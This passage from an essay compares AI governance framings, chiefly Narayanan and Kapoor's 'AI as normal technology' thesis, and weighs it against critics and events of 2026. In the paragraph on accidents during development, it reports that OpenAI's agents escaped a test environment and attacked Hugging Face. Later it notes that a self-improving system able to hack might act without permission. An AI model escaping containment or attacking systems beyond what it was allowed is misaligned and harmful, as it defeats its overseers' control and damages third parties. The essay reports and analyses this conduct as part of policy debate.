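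*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) describes a study of international bodies by Turobov's project. The researchers expected the bodies to split into camps but found them pursuing similar goals by different means. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on human officials to authorise decisions that use AI, the Southeast Asian association ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense locally. Turobov calls such rules functionally equivalent and thinks governments could recognise one another's protections without adopting identical laws.

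He also argues that countries gain power by hosting the talks where governments negotiate rules. ASEAN, for instance, deals with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives without joining a side. This could help its members bargain over trade and standards, but it gives them much less influence over whether an American or Chinese company trains a dangerous model. Agreement in policy documents also doesn't show that governments enforce similar protections.

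### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different starting point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They use "normal" to describe current AI, to predict what it will be like for the foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. They reject the view that AI is something like a separate species that may become superintelligent.

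In Narayanan and Kapoor's framing, the problem is that society is badly prepared for a powerful tool. The cause is how people and institutions use it, and responsibility is spread among many of them. The remedy is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover. This framing covers distribution better than the four main ones do, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's downsides to resemble those of earlier technologies under capitalism, such as inequality.

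Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic transformation to take decades because it requires several steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each step can only go so fast, so a better model doesn't speed up the others. American air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the cost.

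*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that people who have access to a tool don't necessarily use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. But use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, which suggests that barriers to use can fall quickly.

### Resilience or restriction?

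Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from criminals, who can use a new model immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action.

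They reply that restricting dangerous models gains a few months at most, because rivals and open models soon catch up. Nuclear controls could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent. They prefer measures that work wherever an attack comes from: paying people to find software flaws, helping schools and hospitals defend their systems, and screening orders for synthetic biological materials.

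Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out restrictions, but they set a higher bar for measures that have more of three features. The government's shutdown of Anthropic's models, a month after they wrote, has all three.

| Feature of an extraordinary measure | Shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Voluntary review before release |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts activity because of a harm that hasn't occurred | Yes | Only if the company agrees to wait |
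| Burdens someone other than the wrongdoer | Yes, Anthropic and its users | Yes, but lightly |
| Bypasses normal lawmaking | Yes, by a private letter | Yes, by executive order |

The main weakness of resilience is that it requires thousands of hospitals, utilities and agencies to act, whereas a restriction can start with one order. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work. They also accept that reviews before release could help defenders prepare.

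Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weaker when applied to accidents during development. Their guide says risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so the speed of development matters less. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after escaping from a test environment. Even if the test counts as a kind of deployment, most of the safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would come too late, because those safeguards apply to products that companies have already released.

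### Does the pace of 2026 refute it?

The prediction is about effects on society, so rapid progress alone doesn't refute it. It has held up fairly well on jobs so far. In a June 2026 essay that the programmer Willison quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI hasn't caused mass layoffs even in software engineering, where few regulations restrict its use. The historian Lee Vinsel likewise finds that people are adopting generative AI in an ordinary, even boring way (Vinsel, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

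Self-improvement is a harder test of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. In September 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to AI that could improve itself repeatedly, and conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if such AI arrived. In August 2026 they still argued, in the title of an essay in *At a glance*, that agents couldn't do open-ended AI research. But AI now writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research, so "nowhere close" looks wrong. They also argue that even a self-improving system would need customers, permits and factories. That is a good reason to expect delays in the economy, but a system that can hack might act without waiting for any of these.

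The essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects can be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. But it suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because an abnormal technology makes strong defences more urgent. It also concludes that the West must keep control of AI's direction, so rejecting the "normal technology" framing can lead back to the framing of strategic advantage.

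Others worry that the word "normal" will make people complacent about harms that already exist. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, points out that the argument against drastic measures doesn't apply to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs.

### The case for leaving things out

Framings are also useful because they leave things out. An agency with 30 days to examine a model can find out whether it helps hackers, but it can't also settle who should profit from AI, what Africa's role should be and whether the president might misuse the model. If it tried to answer all of these questions, it would probably do the hacking test badly.

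Adding more concerns can also make a framing incoherent. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who combine their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, risk an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". The two views rest on different accounts of how technology changes society, so a compromise between them may produce a forecast that neither account supports. Narayanan and Kapoor still look for policies that both camps can accept.

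This defence works when the missing concern wouldn't change the decision. The translator's lost income, for example, is no reason to skip the hacking test. But merging the leading AI companies into one national project could end the race between them and make their models easier to guard. People who considered only rivalry and foreign threats might therefore approve the plan without asking who would give the project's AI its orders.
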